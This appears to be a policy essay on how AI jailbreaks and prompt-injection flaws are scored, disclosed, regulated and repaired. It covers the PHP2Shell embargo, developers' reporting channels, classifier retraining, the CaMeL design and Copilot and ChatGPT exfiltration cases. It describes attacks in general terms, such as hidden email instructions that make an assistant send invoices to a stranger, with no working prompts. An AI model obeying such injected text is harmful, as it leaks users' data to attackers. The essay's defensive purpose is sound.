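| Frontier Model Forum | A jailbreak | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment |
| CNAS | A jailbreak | How universal it is, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the content is, how many people can get it |
| 0DIN | A jailbreak technique | Vendors and models affected, range of subjects, quality of the output |
| MLCommons | A whole system | How much less often it behaves safely under attack |

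The three criteria that Ferreira names for the Forum's scale closely match Anthropic's first three, but they don't include discoverability. A scale without it would be more stable, because publishing a technique wouldn't change its score, but it would also treat a secret technique as just as urgent as one that thousands of people are already using. Scales like this are hard to set, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks as challenging, although every member has published a safety policy that covers them.

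Hayum's scale includes depth, a criterion that neither of these makes explicit. A jailbreak might work for one question, a longer conversation, or an agent that works on a task for hours. Depth matters more as models get better at long tasks, because an attacker who can jailbreak an agent may be able to leave the whole attack to it.

0DIN's formula is the easiest to check:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

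BV, BM and RT are the shares of vendors, models and test subjects on which the technique works, and FD is the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% answer quality, scores 6.95.

A technique that works perfectly on every subject but on only one of the ten models gets a lower score, 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, even if that model is by far the most capable in the world. The formula also gives every subject the same weight, though 0DIN's subjects range from nerve agents to the first chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The score would be a bad trigger for a legal duty, because it doesn't measure whether the answers make anyone more dangerous. It may still be a reasonable way to rank techniques for a bounty program, since developers learn the most from techniques that work everywhere.

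MLCommons compares how often a system gives acceptable answers normally and under attack. If a system did so 98% of the time normally and 80% under attack, its "resilience gap" would be 18 percentage points. A regulator could use this to set a minimum standard without arguing about each jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures the attacker's costs. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300 in July, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price in dollars is easy to understand, and it reflects how often attacks fail, because failed attempts also cost money. But a developer can't use either measure to decide which of today's reports to deal with first.

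### Who should give the score

A developer that rates its own flaws has good reason to score them low, since a high score means more work, bad publicity and perhaps the loss of a product. It has even more influence over the score if it also helps design the scale. Anthropic is drafting CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Resilient Cyber warns that a scale controlled by the companies being graded will struggle to gain trust.

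Even without a formal scale, AI companies already contest how severe reported flaws are, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave says the companies listen to reports but decide on their own when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so a researcher without such contacts probably gets a worse response.

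Medical device makers also rate the flaws in their own devices, but the FDA can inspect their reasoning and refuse to clear their next product. AI companies have less to fear from a dishonest rating. Researchers and governments aren't neutral either. Researchers may want high scores, which bring larger rewards and more attention, and a government that has already restricted a model over a jailbreak won't want to hear that it was trivial.

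No independent body yet grades disputed cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could help companies agree on a scale, but it would be a poor judge of flaws in its founders' models. Hayum wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. CAISI has at least some of the necessary skills. According to Resilient Cyber, it confirmed Anthropic's figure for how well the new classifier blocks the technique reported in June.

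The developer could score each flaw first and publish its points on each axis. The outside body would need to step in only when the reporter or a regulator objected. Many disputes would probably be about capability gain, which someone can test by giving the same task to other public models and tools. The published comparison would have to leave out the dangerous details.

Honest raters may also disagree. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for CJS, and even the accountant's simple case moves from medium to high on CVSS depending on whether asking for a summary counts as an action by the victim. MLCommons avoids part of the problem by using the same evaluators for the normal and attacked versions of a system. A trial for CJS would take few resources. Anthropic could give the same 20 jailbreaks to its own staff, a competitor, a few outside researchers and CAISI, and publish how often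 they chose the same level. If their ratings often differed, the scale could still help people discuss a jailbreak, but it would be too unreliable for deciding when a company has broken the law.

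## Reporting a flaw and the deadlines that follow

A company can score and repair a flaw only if it knows about it. In ordinary software, researchers and vendors (the companies or projects that maintain the software) have settled on coordinated disclosure, which usually goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor.
2. The vendor repeats the attack to confirm that the flaw is real.
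3. The two sides agree on a publication date and keep the flaw secret until then. This period is the embargo.
4. The vendor writes a repair and tests it.
5. On the agreed day the vendor releases the repair and the researcher publishes the details.

Each side gives something up. The researcher waits to publish and take the credit. The vendor would prefer that nobody ever heard of the flaw, but accepts publication in exchange for time to fix it. The public spends some weeks exposed to a flaw it doesn't know about, and in return can install a repair on the day attackers learn the details. If the vendor misses the date, the researcher publishes anyway, because without that threat a vendor could accept the report and do nothing.

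### How long a researcher should wait

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the CERT Coordination Center publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The center thinks that large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help. It also thinks that keeping flaws secret indefinitely would backfire, because researchers whom vendors ignore tend to publish everything to force a repair.

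Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met that deadline, it held back the details for another 30 days while users installed the patch (Willis, 2025). Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of this "90 + 30" rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13, 2026. Attackers can now use language models to work out which flaw a patch repairs, so quickly that she treats the time this takes as roughly zero. The extra 30 days no longer kept the details from attackers and gave users a false sense of safety.

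Project Zero now publishes flaws after 90 days, whether or not they have been fixed (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the new deadlines start in 2027 and were shortened because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The argument is sound as long as vendors can meet the shorter deadline. If a criminal is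 likely to find the flaw within two months anyway, a three-month embargo mostly keeps potential victims from learning about it.

### The PHP embargo

In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, failed just before the fix was due to be released.

The main problem was two years old by then. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, every possible fix risked breaking something, and the small security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

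On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, sent further attacks on August 24. The repair then became the foundation's top priority. It touched 390 files, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, and came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report. Daubois's timeline makes it possible to work out what a strict deadline would have done:

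| Deadline | Details public on | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | September 10 | Team had not yet opened a fix for review |
| 45 days | September 25 | Team opened the fix for review that day |
| 60 days | October 10 | Unfinished |
| 90 days | November 9 | Released 19 days earlier |

This case supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. The problem went unrepaired for two years while nobody outside pressed for a repair. But once several people were working on it full time, they still needed more than twice the 30 days that Project Zero will allow from 2028. A strict 30-day rule would have given attackers the details six weeks before website owners could protect themselves, unless the deadline had made the team faster. The CERT Coordination Center's exception for changes to core components looks wise here.

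The embargo broke two days before the planned release on Thursday, October 22, when the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. The PHP team moved the release up to Wednesday. Calif then posted a video of the attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. On Wednesday morning the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence so that it could prepare, published packages containing the fix more than six hours before anyone else.

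Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because attackers were already using the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026). The foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives Lorenc some support, since it dates the first attempts to October 17, before the leak. But attempts don't show that any attack succeeded, and by publishing early Chainguard let anyone study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

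Moussouris, who has coordinated disclosures of this kind since 2008, points out that each additional party raises the odds of a leak. The risk grows the same way it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. If each party has an independent 2% chance of leaking, an embargo with five parties fails about 10% of the time and one with 30 parties about 45% of the time. The PHP case involved several teams of finders, PHP's own developers and the distributors.

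She also describes a newer problem, which is that a hint about a bug may be enough for others to find it. Lorenc told The Register that after one of the researchers mentioned a coming PHP bug, his own team found the same bugs that night with an advanced AI model. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw. Willis expected this to give attackers no real help because the announcements contained no technical details. Willis was probably right in 2025, but that expectation now seems optimistic.

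The leak also misled people about how to protect themselves. Daubois found that the rumors were right about the danger, but the setting that most people recommended switching off was related to the other flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the official advisory's first stopgap. Someone who followed the popular advice may have felt safe while still exposed to the main flaw.

More than 30 UK government services went offline while staff applied the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported real attacks but not the mass exploitation that had been feared, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. That's hard to judge, because the shutdowns and quick patching may have prevented mass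 attacks.

### Where to send a jailbreak

For all its troubles, the PHP embargo had an address for reports, a planned date and a public advisory at the end. Someone who jailbreaks an AI model often has none of these. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research organization, and Gleave described the main developers' channels in August 2026:

| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
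| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty program for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks (Fable 5) | Open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; publication once the timing is agreed; free to tell other affected vendors |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty program for accepted applicants | Agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
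| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No acknowledgement |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | None; outside its disclosure program | None |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's address. He included screenshots of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts blacked out. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and the account is his own. xAI may have read the report and acted without telling him. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the company acted on his report or never read it, and he has no date after which he may reasonably go public.

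The confidentiality agreements have a legitimate purpose, because a researcher who publishes a weapons jailbreak before the company fixes it could help someone kill people. Silence about jailbreaks the company has already fixed is harder to justify. From next year Anthropic will give other vendors 30 days to repair a serious flaw before it publishes, while participants in its own weapons-jailbreak program may never publish without its consent. Part of the difference is defensible, since a PHP patch closes the hole for everyone who installs it, whereas an old jailbreak may work again in a slightly altered form. That is a reason to keep the prompt secret, but not to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to respond.

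Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that Anthropic's cyber channel is so much more open than its weapons channel because of outside pressure, more than the size of the risk. Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the government's order against Fable 5 in June. If they are right, companies can run open channels when they have to, and a legal duty to accept reports would require something Anthropic already does.

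Closed reporting channels also drive people away. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote a Hacker News user who wanted to work on OpenAI's biology bounty but balked at the confidentiality agreement. Others post their jailbreaks on X. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. In its general guidance, the CERT Coordination Center advises people to consider the legal implications of a confidentiality agreement before they report a flaw.

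Some things have changed since August. The severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum published in November partly provides the public grading rules that Gleave and Barton-Cooper wanted. Anthropic's shorter deadlines, also from November, don't help someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic.

### Legal protection for the person who reports

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so the developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Many software companies promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules of their security programs, which is known as a safe harbor. Gleave and Barton-Cooper warn that safe harbor may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because so many of those programs exclude them.

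Since 2022, the Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law. The policy covers testing for security flaws, so whether it protects a researcher who tests for jailbreaks may depend on the disputed question of whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

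In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute proposed that developers adapt bug bounties and disclosure programs to cover what they call safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks. They said programs should have a clear scope and warned that a program can't make up for weak underlying security, since someone still has to sort the reports and act on them. Developers don't have to follow this advice.

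### One form for many recipients

Many researchers don't know where to report flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The longest form has 53 fields, and OpenAI's security form has 7. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed the model, for example through a website or another company's product, to fix a flaw, but most forms have a field only for the model's name.

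Nine of the 12 systems allow some form of public disclosure, which seems better than what Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe. But these are mostly general forms for reporting security flaws or incidents, and the bounty programs for weapons jailbreaks have separate, stricter terms. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

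FLARE-AI, the system they built, lets someone write one report and send it to many places. Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that works on three companies' models. She first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers yes only to the second, and the form then shows her the questions about attackers. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. When she names the three models, the software suggests sending the report to their developers and to suitable security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI then sends it to the ones she chooses, by email or directly into their systems, in a format that software can sort.

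If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the form doesn't take the report and directs them to the proper authorities instead, because possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it.

The accountant could use the same form. She would answer yes to the first question, because the stranger already has her invoices. She would have to name the email product as well as the model, because a report that named only the model might never reach the small firm that could stop its assistant from sending mail without approval.

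FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which is sensible because a database of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract thieves. The system makes reporting easier but doesn't require anyone to respond. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who refiled flaws they had found before. They haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they stress that it isn't a tool for the reports that regulators require.

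### When one technique works on several companies' models

The jailbreaks that CERT published in April 2025 worked on as many as eight companies' services. A researcher who finds such a flaw has to notify every affected company, but an agreement with the first may forbid telling the others. Gleave and Barton-Cooper call this legally ambiguous under the current bounty terms, and the ambiguity will keep cautious researchers silent. A law could void any clause that stops a researcher from warning other affected developers, since such a clause protects at most the first developer's reputation.

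The embargo is also harder to manage, because the slowest company determines how long the danger lasts. But AI companies have one advantage over PHP. When Chainguard shipped the fix early, anyone could inspect its packages. A developer that adds a classifier to a model on its own computers publishes nothing to inspect, so it can protect its users as soon as the classifier is ready, without waiting for the others. An attacker who already has the technique will notice that it has stopped working and try another company's model, but he could have done that anyway.

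Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to handle all this. It would take reports year-round, rate them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers contribute to, and report how long each developer took. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done much of this for software since 1988.

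The proposal would remove most of the problems with the current agreements, and its published repair times would help a regulator. It would also put the most dangerous jailbreaks in one place and add parties to every embargo, which is a risk by Moussouris's argument. The risk seems acceptable if the clearinghouse sends the working prompt only to affected developers and tells everyone else just that a report exists. A bigger problem is that joining would be voluntary, and the developers that now ignore reports have the least reason to join.

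### When publication helps attackers more than users

Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on whether readers can protect themselves. Website owners could install the PHP patch, so they needed a prominent, immediate announcement. The accountant could also act on a warning, even before a full repair. A warning that names the product and the precaution helps her more than it helps the attacker, as long as it omits the wording of the attack.

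An ordinary user has no use for the details of a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons. Other developers, government testers and some researchers can use the details, but they can receive them privately. The rest of the public has an interest in knowing that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and when the company fixed it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose much the same division. Their agreements would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait.

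The PHP case suggests some caution about "general terms", since one remark was enough for a skilled team. But the remark helped because the team learned from it that a particular, very widely used program contained something worth finding. Attackers already assume that every AI model has jailbreaks, so they learn very little from an announcement that one more exists. They learn much more from a description of the method, which may stay useful for years against open-weight models whose users never install a better version.

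### Deadlines set by law

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary. Four laws require some AI companies to report to a government:

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available (for incidents, one month after the fuller notice) |
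| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
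| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on September 11, 2026. They apply only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, but no one needs to have been harmed. A jailbreak that only a researcher has used therefore doesn't count. It's less clear whether the rules cover a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot from his own account, because he has permission to use the system, though not in that way. The accountant's case fits the definition far better.

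The Act applies to software and hardware products and the remote computing they need to work. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it may cover a phone app that depends on the same model. This distinction makes some sense in a law about products, but it's odd when the same jailbreak works equally well through both.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however they offer them, so it covers a hosted chatbot. A jailbreak doesn't trigger the duty unless it leads to a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which is voluntary and which Meta declined to sign. The code also expects signatories to revise their risk assessment when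 something seriously undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak could well do that, but revising a document is a much weaker duty than reporting within days.

California's law covers hosted models too, and also leaves out jailbreaks that have caused no harm. Its critical safety incidents are mostly events in which people have died or been injured, or in which a catastrophic risk has become real. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. The theft of $2 million through hidden instructions in emails would fall far short. An incident can count without any harm only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases the catastrophic risk, which doesn't describe a user's jailbreak.

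New York's legislature passed a broader version of its bill in June 2025. That version made a critical failure of a model's controls reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, which might have included a serious jailbreak. The governor signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended definition of what is reportable is similar to California's. It covers hosted models, but generally not a jailbreak that hurts nobody.

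So Anthropic would probably not have had to report the jailbreak behind the June order under any of these laws, even though the US government thought it serious enough to restrict the model. The FDA, by contrast, requires a device maker with an uncontrolled risk to report it, or else to warn customers within 30 days and repair it within 60, even if no patient has been hurt. The AI laws also set no deadline for repairing the flaw, only for telling the government.

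If a legislature wanted to cover serious jailbreaks before they cause harm, it would have to decide when the deadline starts to run. Such deadlines usually run from when the company becomes aware of the problem or decides that it qualifies. A company that never reads its reports could argue that it was never aware, and one that fears being sued over what it knew has another reason not to look. The deadline should therefore run from the day the report arrives at a published address, with a short period, perhaps a week, for the company to confirm receipt and say whether it can reproduce the attack. Under that rule, the deadline for Barton-Cooper's report would have started to run when the email arrived in October 2025, regardless of the automated reply.

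## How a deployed model is repaired, and how long it takes

A deadline that starts the day a report arrives makes sense only if the developer can repair the product in time. Repairs take anywhere from minutes to most of a year, depending on how much of the product has to change.

| Repair | What changes | What needs testing | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban or feature switch | Who can use the product, or what it can do | Whether the right account or feature is off | Minutes to hours |
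| New system prompt | The standing instructions | The reported attack and a sample of ordinary requests | Hours to days |
| Retrained classifier | The filter around the model | Old and new attacks, and harmless requests that resemble them | A day to three weeks |
| Further training | The model itself | Everything customers use the model for | Weeks to months |
| Redesign | What the model's output can set in motion | The whole product | Months |

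The classifier times come from actual cases. The others are rough estimates.

### Bans, switches and new instructions

Once a developer notices the man who got a program for attacking a hospital, its quickest response is to close his account. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of the methods that large AI developers use, also lists human review of suspicious conversations and, in severe cases, a report to the police. None of these measures changes the model, so the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and for him if he opens another account, although identity checks make that harder. A mistaken ban affects few people but cuts off their access completely, so someone should first check that the account doesn't belong to, for example, the hospital's own security staff.

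The software firm can switch off automatic sending in the accountant's assistant. This protects all its customers at once, even from attacks nobody has reported yet, but takes the feature away from everyone who used it properly. The model still follows strangers' instructions, so a stranger who can no longer get the invoices could have the assistant put his bank details into the accountant's summary of a supplier's email.

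The firm could instead add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in emails. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested an automated version of this repair in *Rapid Response*. A language model wrote a passage to add to every user's request, and revised it until it blocked the known attacks without spoiling the answers to similar harmless requests. The passage made attacks less successful, but retraining a classifier worked better. The new sentence joins the same stream of text as the attack, so the attacker can try to get the model to ignore it. It also becomes part of every honest customer's request, and may change answers unrelated to the attack.

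### Teaching a classifier from one example

Blocking the exact wording of a single successful jailbreak does little, because the attacker can change a few words. Peng and colleagues had a language model identify the strategy behind the example and write 1,000 similar jailbreak attempts per strategy for other harmful requests. They trained an existing classifier on these attempts and on harmless conversations, then set its threshold so that refusals stayed at about the same rate as before.

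The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three models. With one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. A filter that searched for text patterns did well against the original attacks but much worse against the altered ones. Writing more practice attacks helped the classifier far more than using a better model to write them.

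The experiment counted examples, not hours, and it assumed that someone would recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, supply the hours. Since April 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor has used their system to update a classifier that it provides to customers such as banks. A typical update goes like this:

1. Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples (about 2 hours).
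2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless (5 hours).
3. The system checks the examples and keeps mostly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about (3 hours).
4. It trains a new classifier (6 hours).

An update takes 16 hours in total. Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed another round of training and took 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

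The harmless examples are there to prevent false alarms. One attack disguised requests by rewriting them in classical Chinese, so the system also wrote harmless requests in classical Chinese. Without these examples, the classifier might have learned to block the style. On requests about gambling, the update raised the share of harmful requests caught from 43% to 99% and cut the share of harmless ones wrongly blocked from 18% to 1.5%. For a type of role-play jailbreak, it cut the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked from 67% to 1.7%. So a repair can block fewer harmless requests while stopping more attacks, although Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

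A new version has to pass a test before release. If C is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and P is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, its score is

F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

multiplied by 100. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system writes new examples. Anything in between gets extra training. Sangfor's staff take over after two failures, which happened with 1 of the 15 threats in the first two months. That attack used a language in which the models writing the examples were weak.

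The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a classifier could lose 5 points at every update and still pass. This hasn't happened at Sangfor, where the score on the first of the six threats was 96.65 after the update for that threat and 96.24 five updates later. A regulator that borrowed the rule should still compare each version with the best earlier one.

Several of the paper's authors have ties to Sangfor, and the results come from one company's classifier, which handles only single requests or exchanges and so cannot catch a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation. The 16 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices the threat. Ming and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, AdaptiveGuard, which starts a repair automatically when requests look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never started one for two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary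 text. Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from its customers, so even a highly automated repair depends on a working channel for reports.

### Training the model again

A new classifier doesn't make the model any less able to write the hospital program, and anyone who gets around the classifier can still ask for it. To change that, the developer has to train the model itself, for example on new attacks paired with the refusals it should have given.

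This takes much more testing, because the same model writes code, translates contracts and answers medical questions, and the training can affect any of these. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer who keeps patching new jailbreaks may end up with a model that refuses legitimate requests, such as medical questions. Sangfor's classifier is small enough to train in six hours, but the leading models are far larger, and checking them after training probably takes longer than the training itself.

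The repair can also break another safeguard. Some developers use probes, which are simple classifiers that take the numbers inside a model as input while it writes. Probes generally need retraining for every new version of the model, though this is quick and takes little compute. A developer that forgot to retrain them could have the kind of problem Abbott had when new software in its transmitters clashed with old software in its defibrillators.

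Safety training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its underlying abilities in place. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge entirely, which is called unlearning, but a fairly small amount of further training may bring it back. Much of this knowledge also has good uses that removal would prevent, such as helping a hospital find flaws in its own software.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the controls

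Even with these repairs, if the accountant's assistant can send mail freely, there is some risk that a stranger will control what it sends. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design to address this risk that builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models.

Suppose the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail to be sent to her colleague Maria. A "privileged" model reads her request, but none of the mail, and writes a short program that fetches the mail, gets a summary and sends it to Maria. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To get the summary, it gives the mail to a second, "quarantined" model that can't use tools. The stranger's paragraph reaches only this second model. It can distort the summary, but the program has no step for sending invoices, and the quarantined model can't add one.

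If she asks the assistant to send an invoice to the address in a client's email, the program is correct, but hidden text in the email could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of the client's. CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value and checking the tags against a set of rules before it uses a tool, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the rules can stop. One rule might forbid sending private files to any address taken from an incoming email, but that would also block her reasonable request unless she confirmed the address herself.

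In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the CaMeL design with five models in systems where a coordinating agent hands work to specialized agents. On 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On another set of tasks, with injected instructions, it lowered the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

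Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this evidence a firm adding CaMeL to it would make it less useful without gaining protection. But these attacks came from a standard test, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale trials in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. The main reason to accept the loss of usefulness is that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

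The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. For example, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to the agent that sends messages, and that agent treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by giving untrusted text a separate channel between agents, with a further loss of 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the two strongest models. They tested CaMeL without any rules about data, so their results show how well it protects the plan, but not data such as the address on an invoice. Adding rules would probably block some additional legitimate tasks.

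CaMeL works poorly for some products. The privileged model can't plan for a request like "do whatever Tom asks in his email", because the plan depends on text the model must not see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The approach works for these agents, but the planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen, and it has to cover many more possibilities when the task is vague. CaMeL also doesn't prevent the hospital jailbreak, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted.

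A firm that adopts the design has to describe in advance the format of everything its tools return, write the rules and retest the whole product. This work is much easier before the product has customers.

### Five repairs and their dates

Prompt injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT give some idea of how long repairs take. In January 2025 the security company Aim discovered EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee never opened it. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft resolved the flaw on its own servers that month. Radware (2025) reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research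 feature to OpenAI, and Paganini's *ShadowLeak* gives its timeline.

The three more recent flaws, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, are all in Copilot and required one click on a prepared link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* covers Reprompt and SearchLeak. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* gives the dates for CoSnitch.

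| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months | Change on Microsoft's servers, after a failed attempt |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | Change to the hosted service |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months | Patch to Copilot |
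| SearchLeak | Copilot Enterprise Search | No date given | Around June 2026 | Unknown | Change on Microsoft's servers |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | About 8 months | Change on Microsoft's servers |

Of the four repairs with known dates, only ShadowLeak's took less than 60 days. The companies run these products themselves, so waiting for customers to install updates can't explain the other three. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that EchoLeak took so long partly because this kind of flaw was new and Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams. That explanation was fair in early 2025, but it is less convincing for CoSnitch, which was reported to Microsoft almost a year later and took about twice as long to fix. Anthropic needed less than three weeks for its Fable 5 classifier, but it had a model off the market at the time.

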